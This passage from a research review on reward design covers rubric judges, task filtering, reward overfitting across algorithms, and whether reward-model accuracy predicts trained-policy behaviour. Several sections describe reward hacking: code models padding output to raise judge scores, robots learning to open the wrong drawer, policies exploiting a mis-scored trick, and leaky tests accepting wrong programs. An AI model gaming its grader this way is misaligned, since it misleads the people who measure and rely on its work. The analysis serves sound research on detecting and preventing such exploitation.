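Each v is 1 if the work meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure makes the whole reward 0. An agent that meets each criterion 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would earn this sparse reward in 11 per cent of attempts with ten criteria and in 0.3 per cent with 26. Averaging the criteria would make the reward denser and give more feedback, but it would also reward an agent that skips the hardest ones.

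The Qwen team tested a rubric on 671 web-design tasks, with an average of 25.9 criteria per task covering function, content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The judge's ranking of eight models was close to the ranking from human ratings, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.91 depending on the setup. But the judge agreed with human raters on only 34 to 41 per cent of individual head-to-head comparisons. The low agreement may be partly due to ties, but it suggests that the model ranking was close to the human one because errors averaged out over hundreds of tasks. GRPO can rely on such averaging less than an evaluation of a few models can, because it compares a handful of attempts at one task.

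Agents can also learn to exploit the judge's scoring. When the judge saw only the code and screenshots of the page, models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. The team then built a judge that uses a recording of a program clicking, scrolling and filling in forms on the page. Training with this judge gave better results on test tasks, and code length stayed stable.

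### Filtering out bad tasks

Developers now screen tasks before training because many have bad graders. In *The Verification Horizon*, a language-model agent explores each task and decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. Measured against human labels, the best version scored 91 out of 100 at judging clarity and 81 at judging the match, on a scale that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Judging the match is harder because the agent has to work out what the tests check.

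Training on the filtered tasks led to better results on two software-repair benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same result on SWE-bench Verified. The paper shows these results only as training curves, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. The much larger gain of 20.3 points came from the behaviour monitor, which changes the reward during training and leaves the tasks unchanged.

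*T1* (2026) also gives the most weight among its eight criteria to whether the grader matches the instruction, because otherwise an agent can lose reward for missing a requirement it was never told about. One round of screening accepted 5,902 tasks, rejected 5,847 and rated 3,251 borderline.

Yao and colleagues found at least one defect in more than 60 per cent of the TMax tasks, most often a grader that was too easy to satisfy. They then had a second model judge 120 of the tasks without seeing the first model's labels. It agreed on 94 of the 105 tasks that the first model had called defective, but on only 6 of the 15 that the first model had called clean. Filters that use a model as judge therefore appear more reliable when they reject a task than when they pass one.

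They then removed tasks that a strong model failed twice, which left about 3,500. A small language model averaged 12.5 per cent on four outside benchmarks before this training, 17.7 per cent after training on 3,500 randomly chosen unfiltered tasks, and 19.4 per cent after training on the filtered ones. The improvement from filtering is plausible but uncertain, since each result comes from three seeds with standard deviations of about 1 point. The full method also penalised repeated commands, which may account for part of the difference.

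### Whether checkable tasks represent the work that matters

The main criticism of this approach is that it changes what is being measured. *The Verification Horizon* itself points out that researchers rewrite tasks to suit a grader, drop those that are hard to check automatically, or grade only some aspects of the work. A method that outperforms others on the remaining tasks might do worse on the ones left out.

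Even in programming, where checking is supposed to be easy, tests can miss differences in quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some reflect better engineering decisions. In the hard-to-check fields that Huang and colleagues list, a good result may depend on expert judgement or take years to show.

Removing tasks with unclear instructions makes the reward more reliable, but it can make the selection of tasks worse. Real requests are often unclear, and part of doing a job well is noticing this and asking for clarification. A benchmark without such requests can't show which agent handles them better.

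Supporters can reply that more kinds of work are becoming checkable. People in the industry expect many more tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. This answers the criticism better for routine work than for work whose quality people dispute.

The Qwen team used people's reactions instead. They collected 125,528 records of software engineers working with a coding assistant, and had a language model label each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding opening requests, 20 per cent of the replies were rejections and 3.5 per cent were approvals, since satisfied people usually move on to the next request. Training that steered the model away from the rejected behaviour raised its score on an internal software benchmark to 28.1 per cent, compared with 14.8 per cent for ordinary training on the same records.

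This suggests that users' reactions contain useful information about how to do the work. But three of the five benchmarks in the experiment were versions of SWE-bench, which use test suites, and the team did not report whether the engineers preferred working with the new model.

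## Does the choice of reward decide which method looks best?

A benchmark can use a single reward if every sensible reward would rank the same method first. Otherwise, researchers have to vary the reward or make finding one part of each method. The five views disagree on whether the best method depends on the reward, but experiments can help settle the question. On a task with a trusted metric, a researcher can train the same algorithms on several rewards and check whether their ranking on that metric changes.

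### How a reward overfits

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a reward that works well with one algorithm also works well with others. It uses Hungry Thirsty, a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world of food and water. Each attempt lasts 200 steps, and the agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. As before, a thirsty agent cannot eat, and the task metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry.

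A reward in this world is a list of four numbers, one each for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1, and left out rewards that plainly favour standing at the water and drinking. That gave them 5,196 rewards to test.

They call the combination of an algorithm, its settings and an environment a *learning context*. A reward r₁ is *overfitted* to some contexts D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

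M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

M is the expected task metric of the policies that a reward produces, and D is a wider range of contexts. The idea comes from overfitting in machine learning, where a model does well on the examples it learned from and badly on new ones.

The first experiments used Q-learning, which keeps a table of expected returns. The team changed either the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the table, and trained ten agents on each reward in each setting. One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained on this reward averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, and about 12,600 at 0.99.

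To see how common this was, Booth and colleagues ranked the rewards in each context and compared the rankings using *Kendall's tau*, the statistic behind the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of reward pairs ranked in the same order in both contexts, minus the share ranked in opposite orders. A tau of 0.12 means that about 56% of pairs are in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

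| Rewards tested | Contexts compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
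| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |

The comparison of algorithms used only 107 rewards, all written by people, because three of the four algorithms train neural networks and are much slower. DDQN is a refinement of deep Q-networks, and A2C is a simpler relative of PPO. A2C and PPO had the highest tau and were the only pair to share a best reward, which was the task metric itself.

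One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Over 5,000 training attempts, that is about 46 steps without hunger per attempt with DDQN and almost none with A2C. When the team repeated the test with 30 more runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still statistically significant but considerably smaller, probably because the team had picked this reward for its extreme result.

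Chance also lowers the correlations in the table. Each score averages only ten runs, so even two repeats of the same context would not produce the same ranking of the rewards. The results also come from only one small grid world with a four-number reward.

These correlations compare rankings of rewards, whereas a benchmark ranks algorithms. Suppose algorithm A scores 80 with one reward and 90 with another, while algorithm B scores 30 and 20. The two rewards rank in opposite order for A and B, but A wins with both. The study shows that a reward can favour an algorithm, but the correlations don't show how often this changes which algorithm wins.

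### Thirty people design a reward

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could in an hour. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and the designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain task metric, but nearly all the participants shaped their rewards. They tried four reward functions on average.

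Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in some layouts. One participant gave the agent 0.5 for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for each step on which it was neither. This works when food and water are in neighbouring corners. When they are in opposite corners, the agent earns more reward by staying at the water and never eating. Most participants chose the reward for each situation by asking how good that situation was. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time.

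The test for overfitting covered the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 (68 per cent), an abandoned reward scored at least 20,000 higher than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One person had discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

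The 68 per cent may be too high. A margin of 20,000 is only four steps per attempt, and each participant had several abandoned rewards and three algorithms, which gave many chances to exceed it by luck. The test also did not account for the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen, so it does not confirm that the final reward was better with those choices. But the participants did what engineers commonly do, and many of them ended up with a reward that works poorly with other algorithms or settings.

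### Ablations with an overfitted reward

An *ablation study* removes one part of an algorithm to test whether it helps. Suppose a team adds a memory to its agent and adjusts the reward until the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Without the memory, success drops to 60 per cent, so the team credits the memory with a gain of 20 percentage points. But the team never adjusted the reward for the version without a memory. With the same effort, that version might also have reached 80 per cent, which would mean the memory doesn't improve the success rate.

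BIRD's ablations largely avoid this problem because each variant searches for its own rewards. For other evaluations, Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once as part of the task for scoring and once as a setting of the algorithm for training.

If the reward is a setting, it makes sense to tune it together with the others. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes and Hoos, 2024) did this for PPO and soft actor-critic in four environments. It found that the best reward and the best algorithm settings often depend on each other. Tuning both together clearly beat the baseline in two environments and was competitive in the other two, with little extra computation.

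### Two algorithms and two rewards on robots

The clearest sign on a realistic robot that a reward can be overfitted to an algorithm comes from *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares PPO with FastTD3, a faster version of the algorithm TD3, on a simulated humanoid that had to walk. The simulator's original reward produced a natural gait with PPO, but with FastTD3 it produced abrupt arm movements that made the policy unfit for a real robot. Seo and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had tuned the reward for PPO, so they strengthened its penalties until FastTD3 walked smoothly. With the new reward, PPO learned slowly and walked too slowly to be useful.

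Each algorithm therefore looked better with the reward tuned for it. The developers judged the gaits by eye and reported no measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown. They kept the PPO-tuned reward for their other benchmark comparisons and concluded that FastTD3 trains humanoid walking faster. They acknowledge that return may not reflect whether a policy is useful in practice.

On another robot, the ranking stayed the same when the reward changed. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu (2026), in *PPO vs. SAC*, simulated a spacecraft whose two arms must each reach a target and turn to the required angle. Soft actor-critic succeeded in 78.6 per cent of attempts and PPO in 7.4 per cent, averaged over five seeds. PPO nevertheless collected about four times as much reward per attempt (1,424 compared with 347), so a comparison by return would have wrongly favoured it. It had learned to hover a few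 centimetres from the targets, where the shaping terms gave it about 2.5 per step.

The two algorithms also used different discount factors. With a reward of 2.5 per step, hovering indefinitely has a discounted total of about 250 under PPO's factor of 0.99 but only 83 under soft actor-critic's 0.97, compared with a reward of 300 for success. But retraining PPO with 0.97 did not help, nor did training it for over 12 times as long.

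Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu then replaced the shaping terms with a potential-based reward, which gives nothing for hovering. Soft actor-critic dropped from 84 to 54 per cent and PPO from 10 per cent to zero. They say soft actor-critic did better because it stores its rare successes and learns from them many times, whereas PPO soon discards them. This is a plausible reason for a ranking to hold across rewards. But the second comparison used one seed, and the researchers tuned both algorithms by hand without equalising the effort. A reward designed for PPO might still have narrowed the gap.

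### Five rewards for defending a network

The most complete comparison comes from cyber defence. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to protect a simulated network of up to 50 computers by restoring compromised machines and placing decoys. They tested every combination of five rewards and two algorithms, PPO and deep Q-networks (DQN), with 25 runs of each combination for every network size and order of play. They scored all agents by the average number of compromised computers, whatever the training reward, so lower is better. The score includes computers that the attacker compromises and the defender restores within the same step, which the usual rewards don't account for.

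| Reward | PPO, all sizes | DQN, all sizes | PPO, 50 computers | DQN, 50 computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no computer is compromised | 2.69 | 1.48 | 9.75 | 2.76 |
| −1 if every computer is compromised | 10.29 | 5.98 | 26.76 | 15.37 |
| Both of the above | 2.00 | 1.12 | 6.58 | 2.68 |
| −1 for each compromised computer | 6.29 | 3.80 | 17.78 | 11.14 |
| The same, plus charges for actions | 6.21 | 5.44 | 16.06 | 20.63 |

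Averaged over all network sizes, DQN beats PPO with every reward. On the largest network, it beats PPO with four of the five rewards. The exception is a reward modelled on the elaborate ones that usually come with cyber-defence simulators, so a benchmark that used only that reward and tested only large networks would rank PPO first. On the smaller networks, PPO is ahead in five of the 20 combinations of reward and network size, but never by more than about 0.4 of a computer.

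The two algorithms also ranked the rewards almost identically. Over all network sizes, only the last two rewards in the table swap places, which gives a tau of 0.8, far higher than any in Hungry Thirsty. These five rewards differ greatly in quality, so changing the algorithm is less likely to reorder them. But Bates and colleagues used near-default settings for both algorithms, and tuning might remove the reversal on the largest network.

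Simple rewards did best here because each attempt starts with a healthy network, so the agent gets the +1 at once and only has to keep getting it. A robot that has to open a closed door gets no reward at the start. The sparse *penalty* did badly with both algorithms, perhaps because it gives less and less feedback as the defence improves.

### Rankings that mostly hold

In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a fixed reward can be enough. They compared seven *world models*, networks that predict what a robot's camera will see after each action, so a policy can practise inside the predicted video. They used each world model to train policies for two tasks with three rewards: a network trained to recognise success, a general vision-language model, and the similarity between the current image and a picture of the goal. They then measured how often each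 policy succeeded in a conventional simulator.

The same two world models took first and second place in all six combinations of task and reward. Across both tasks, the rank correlations between rewards ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. The middle rankings were less stable. On the bottle-adjusting task, Cosmos-Predict-2.5 ranked third of seven models with the trained reward and sixth with the vision-language model's reward.

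Jin and colleagues ran each combination with one seed and reported the best policy found during training, so some of that movement is probably chance. Their three rewards also had the same aim, and nobody had adjusted any of them to suit one world model. This is close to the ideal case for a fixed reward. A reward that somebody has revised for months while training with PPO may favor PPO over other methods.

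### Simple and elaborate rewards in driving

In the CARLA driving simulator, Roach's shaped reward did better at the smaller mini-batch size, and the simple route-completion reward did better at the larger one. The second result is more certain. At the larger size, the standard deviation across the five seeds was at most 3 points, which leaves no doubt that the simple reward did better. At the smaller size, the shaped reward scored 34 ± 7 and the simple reward 21 ± 11, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.06. When each reward is used with its better mini-batch size, the simple reward scores 38 and the shaped reward 34, a difference too small to establish with five seeds.

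Other settings mattered just as much. The shaped reward led to a driving score of 22 with the settings from the original Roach system and 34 with settings borrowed from Atari experiments. When Jaeger and colleagues kept the Roach settings but changed the learning rate and its schedule to the Atari values, the score dropped to 2. The Roach settings update the policy 960 times on each batch of recorded driving, which works only if every update is tiny.

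The practical advantage of the simple reward is that training still works with large mini-batches, which let many simulators collect data in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues used it to train on 300 million steps, 30 times as many as before, and reached a score of 64. Their headline comparison is with the original Roach system, which scored 22, so the 42-point gain reflects different settings and far more data as well as the new reward. A rule-based planner with inside information about the test scenarios scored higher, at 73.

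Jaeger and colleagues then used a second simulator, nuPlan, where they had to add a bonus for every step survived because attempts continue after the car has finished its route. So the simple reward also had to be adapted to its environment. All of these experiments used PPO. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that soft actor-critic might perform worse with the simple reward, since it learns more from immediate feedback. If so, a benchmark that adopted the simple reward would favour PPO over soft actor-critic.

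### Variation between training runs

Results from two rewards can also differ by chance in training. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a language model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. One reward was given for correct decisions. The other added a bonus when cutting the model's written reasoning short would have changed its decision, to make the reasoning matter more. They measured the effect with a *dependence gap*, which is positive if the content of the reasoning influences the decision.

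| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| Accuracy plus bonus | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

The averages differ by 0.056, but runs with the same accuracy reward differ by up to 0.18. A team that trained once with each reward could have found that the bonus helped, hurt or made no difference. Each run's gap was statistically significant when tested across conversations, so a single run would have looked convincing. Testing on more conversations would measure that run more precisely, but it would not show how another run would turn out.

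Mendi and Bent therefore count training runs, not test cases, when they compare rewards. If these six runs are typical, detecting a difference of 0.056 would take about 23 runs per reward, according to the seed formula for a fixed reward. Three runs per reward are too few to show whether the bonus works.

### A crossed design

A benchmark's developers could settle the matter for their own tasks by training every algorithm on every reward. Muslimani and colleagues came close when they tested which rewards were better for their study of reward designers. With 18 combinations of settings for each algorithm, every reward got 540 training runs. But they averaged the results, which suited their purpose and hides which algorithm did well with which reward. A full protocol would have five steps:

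1. *Fix the task metric.* The developers choose it before training and calculate it the same way for every policy, as in the cyber-defence study.
2. *Collect several rewards.* These include the reference reward, a sparse reward and a potential-based one, plus a reward tuned for each algorithm with the same amount of work.
3. *Tune every combination equally.* Each pairing of an algorithm with a reward gets the same number of trial runs to find its settings.
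4. *Train again with new seeds.* The trial runs don't count towards the result, because the best of many trials is partly lucky.
5. *Publish the whole table.* An average over rewards would conceal a reversal.

The quantity to test is how much one algorithm's lead changes between two rewards:

change = [S(A, R₁) − S(B, R₁)] − [S(A, R₂) − S(B, R₂)]

On the 50-computer network, DQN leads PPO by 3.90 computers on the average task metric when the reward combines the two sparse terms, but trails by 4.57 with the most elaborate reward, a change of 8.47. A change matters most when it changes which algorithm leads, as it does here. If one algorithm leads clearly with every reward, a fixed reward is enough to compare them. If the lead switches, the fairest single comparison gives each algorithm the reward that worked best for it in the trial runs.

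This takes many runs, because a change in one algorithm's lead over another is calculated from four averages instead of two. Detecting an effect of a given size therefore takes twice as many runs per combination of algorithm and reward. If 16 seeds are enough to detect a 5-point difference between two algorithms, detecting a 5-point change in that difference takes 32. Three algorithms and four rewards would then take 384 final runs, plus 240 if each combination gets 20 trial runs. An ordinary comparison of three algorithms under one reward would take 48. The cyber-defence experiments used about 1,478 processor days without any tuning. On a physical robot, a team could probably run only two algorithms with two rewards, with enough runs to detect only a large reversal.

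## How accurate must a reward be before a policy is trained on it?

A team with a new reward model or grader must decide whether it is good enough to train on. Training a policy to find out is slow, so teams usually test the reward on recorded attempts first. Two of the five ways to compare methods, comparing rewards directly and measuring a grader's error rate, rely on this shortcut. The first is useful only if the better-scoring reward also trains the better policy, and the second only if the error rate predicts something about training. Results from 2026 appear to conflict. In one experiment, a reward's accuracy predicted the success of trained policies very well. In another, robots trained on an apparently accurate reward learned to open the wrong drawer. In a third, tests that accepted many wrong programs did almost no measurable harm.

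### Reward models for robots

The best evidence for testing a reward's accuracy before training a policy on it comes from Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*. They trained vision-language models to watch a video of a robot's attempt and rate its progress from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's rating and the correct one.

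One experiment tested whether a reward model's errors matter for training, using three simulated robot-arm tasks in which the simulator supplies the correct rating. Versions of one reward model were saved at several stages of its training, and before it had seen any robot videos. Each version supplied the reward for improving a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. Across the versions and tasks, the correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's final success was 0.83.

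The correlation is strong, but the test was narrow because all the versions came from one model. They probably made similar mistakes and differed mainly in how often they made them. The result doesn't show that ranking by this error would be correct for two models with different weaknesses.

Lee and colleagues compared two models on a physical robot arm, along with a person who marked each attempt as a success or failure. They tested each policy 20 times per task.

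| Source of the reward | Error on the RoboReward benchmark | Success, moving a toy monkey | Success, opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Person | – | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate model trained the better policy on both tasks. But with only two models and two tasks, this result would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

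*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards by how well they rank attempts. Its reward model, Robometer, was trained on more than a million recordings. Many of these show failures that nobody had rated, so the model was also trained to predict which of two attempts went better. The test used 976 recordings from three institutions that none of the compared models had trained on. Robometer's final scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.64 (0.66 in the paper's text) with the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B.

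Which of the two RoboReward models is more accurate depends on the test. The 8B version has a much lower error than the 4B version on the RoboReward benchmark (0.665 compared with 0.845), but it ranks attempts slightly worse on Robometer's test. A team choosing between them therefore has to decide whether low error or correct ranking matters more.

Better ranking was associated with faster learning. Liang and colleagues built three versions of Robometer for a simulator: one trained only to predict progress, one also trained to compare pairs of attempts, and one also trained on failed attempts. Their tau values were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.92. On two new tasks, with five seeds each, policies learned fastest with the third version. The team chose tasks that policies can eventually learn with a sparse reward, so the experiment compares learning speed, not final success.

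On a physical robot arm, Robometer raised success on a single-stage task from 20 to 85 per cent, while RoboReward 4B raised it from 20 to 55 per cent. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CRITICHACK* that Robometer makes the same mistake and that the usual checks don't reveal it. In their main task, a simulated arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The simulator records how far each drawer moves, so a program can sort the attempts into successes, wrong-drawer failures and other failures, most of which make little progress.

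The policy initially succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and had wrong-drawer failures in 14.1 per cent. Luo and colleagues then trained it on different rewards and tested the resulting policies from 512 starting situations. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with margins of error between 3 and 5 points.

| Reward | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
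|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's score | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B's score | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion, from the simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with Robometer made the robot better at the task but also more likely to disturb the other drawer, a problem the success rate alone would not have revealed. Both changes appeared in all five runs, and three further runs again produced more wrong-drawer failures than training on true completion did.

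Testing Robometer beforehand would not have helped, at least in the usual way. Its AUROC was 0.850. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between successes and wrong-drawer failures alone, the AUROC was only 0.539. The overall figure is a weighted average:

overall = λ × (success against wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) × (success against other failure)

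Here λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, which is 14.1 ÷ 82.8, or 0.17. The two published figures imply 0.914 for the remaining comparison:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Most failures are easy to recognise, and they dominate the overall AUROC. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

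When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It apparently detects that a drawer is opening but not whether it is the drawer named in the instruction.

### Which outcomes become more common

Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures slightly below successes on average, so it may seem odd that training on it produced more of them. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard model of training, in which the policy maximises

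average reward − β × (divergence from the starting policy)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much training has changed the probabilities of different attempts, and β sets how heavily the expression penalises that change. The policy that maximises the expression multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It does so because the expression equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the policy being trained and this reweighted policy. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same.

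When β is large, training is gentle and e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. An outcome with starting share p and average score m then has a new share of about

p × (1 + (m − M) ÷ β)

where M is the average score of all attempts. The outcome becomes more common whenever m is greater than M. It doesn't have to outscore success, only the average attempt.

In the drawer example, the starting policy has about 17 successes, 14 wrong-drawer failures and 69 other failures per 100 attempts. Robometer's average score is 0.64 for the successes, 0.61 for the wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. The example assumes that β is 0.5 and that every attempt receives the average score for its outcome.

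| Outcome | Attempts before | Score | Weight, e^(2 × score) | Attempts × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17 | 0.64 | 3.60 | 61 | 29% |
| Wrong drawer | 14 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 47 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 99 | 48% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common, and low-scoring failures become less common. If the reward is instead 1 for a true success and 0 for anything else, and β is 1.44, a success has a weight of 2 and every other outcome has a weight of 1. The shares become 29 per cent successes, 12 per cent wrong-drawer failures and 59 per cent low-scoring failures. The success rate is the same as before, but the robot opens the wrong drawer about half as often.

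Real training follows this model only roughly. For instance, the model predicts that training with true completion as the reward would reduce wrong-drawer failures, but they stayed about as common as before. Training can also create behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

An outcome's score should be compared with the average over all attempts only if that outcome can replace any other attempt. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy picked a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy meant not stacking the target. In this case, training should increase decoy stacks only if they score higher than target stacks. Luo and colleagues predicted the result for three arrangements before training. In the arrangement where Robometer gave decoy stacks the higher average score (0.67 compared with 0.55), decoy stacks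 rose from 20 to 69 per cent. In the other two, they fell from 18 per cent to zero, and success reached 88 and 84 per cent.

The outcome of very strong training depends more on the highest individual scores than on averages. In a restricted version of the drawer task, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that shape the robot's movements. One algorithm settled on the highest-scoring patterns, and in both of its runs wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and success fell.

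### A check before training, and a repair

To apply the rule, an engineer runs the starting policy, sorts its attempts by outcome, and checks whether any harmful outcome scores higher on average than the attempts it competes with. This test took between 120 and 512 attempts, while a single training run took 5,040. The test was correct in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full policy, and they had made seven of the nine predictions in advance. In the restricted drawer experiments, the later change in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between those failures' average score and the overall average, but only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and those failures.

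The drawback is that someone must first think of the harmful outcome and know what it competes with. A team that had sorted attempts only into successes and failures would have had nothing to test.

Luo and colleagues also found a way to fix Robometer. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the images again and has Robometer score them. After a wrong-drawer failure, the new images show little change. The average score for these failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training policies on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. Rendering the images again without moving anything did not help. Neither did cancelling the reward whenever another object moved, because successful attempts often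 nudge the other drawers too.

They then ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials per row.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on re-rendered scores | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 14.2-point gap between Robometer and true completion could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 25 points, but its direction matches the simulation. The repair works only where training runs in a simulator, and a simulator that can put drawers back can often also report which drawer opened. So the repair is most useful when a team has many instructions and no time to write a success test for each.

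These results are compatible with the correlation in *RoboReward*, because success also rose under Robometer's score, and Lee and colleagues measured only success. Opening the wrong drawer counts the same as doing nothing by that measure, although it could be much worse in a kitchen or a hospital.

### Low error and high regret

Luo and colleagues also cite Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025), who proved that low prediction error in a reward does not guarantee low regret for a policy trained on it. The error is averaged over the attempts in the data, which may be quite different from those the trained policy makes. EPIC's regret bound avoids this problem only by assuming that the data cover the relevant moves.

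Suppose 999 of 1,000 recorded attempts have a true reward of 0.9, and the reward model predicts exactly that. The remaining attempt is a trick with a true reward of 0, which the model scores as 1. The average error is only 0.001, but the policy that maximises the model's score performs the trick every time and gets a true reward of 0.

This matters more the harder training optimises the policy. In the model of training above, a β of 0.5 raises the trick's share of attempts only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, but a β of about 0.014 raises it to half. The same reward, with the same average error of 0.001, is therefore harmless in light training but disastrous in heavy training.

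### Leaky tests that did little harm

With language models, teams usually ask this question about graders. Rajan's audit showed that many test suites accept wrong repairs, but it did not test what happens when a model trains on those suites. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, from July 2026, reports a preregistered experiment that tested this. The researcher fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

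A language model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained to write short Python programs for 250 tasks. In the "leaky" runs, a program earned the reward if it passed the task's original tests, usually about three. In the "hardened" runs, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests. Everything else was the same, with five seeds per group and 400 training steps. Both groups were then graded on 292 new tasks using the larger test sets.

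The hardened group finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead of the leaky group, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Under the plan, a loss of up to 1.5 points counted as negligible. The leaky group had collected 8.37 points more reward during training, so the weak tests inflated its training score but had little effect on its ability.

The leaky tests did, however, reward 2,821 programs that failed the larger set, and an audit of all of them found that 47.57 per cent were actually wrong. The rest failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits. For two other small models, the shares of wrong programs were 45 and 63 per cent.

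This is probably because the wrong programs gave the model no general trick to learn. On the task that produced the most of them, all 55 truly wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger tests didn't grow during training. That share also didn't grow in 800-step follow-up runs with the two other models, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a modest rise.

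The gap of 0.20 points is less reassuring because training improved both groups by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on one set of new tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on the other. The upper end of the gap's confidence interval is about a third of the average gain. The experiment therefore rules out a large absolute loss, but the leaky tests could still have reduced the benefit of training by about a third.

### Cheap graders

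Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, September 2026) studied graders that apply rubrics to medical, legal and financial answers. They used 12 language models as graders to train models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Three of the strongest available models served as reference judges, which scored the trained models and provided the standard for each grader's accuracy. The accuracy measure was F1, which is high only if a grader approves most of what the reference judges approve and little else.

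A grader's agreement with the references did not reliably predict how well it would train a model. On a mixed set of medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 and 0.37 after training with GPT oss 20B, although GPT oss 20B had the higher F1. On the hard medical questions, two graders had almost the same F1, about 0.76. Training with one of them, Gemma 4 26B, tied for one of the best scores in the experiment. The other was the 8-billion-parameter model itself, which performed worse after training on its own grades than it had before.

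Gemma 4 26B is appealing in practice because it is cheap, at $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the references. Averaged over all three fields, Gemma 4 26B came within 0.010 of the best grader in each comparison and delivered 95 per cent of the available improvement.

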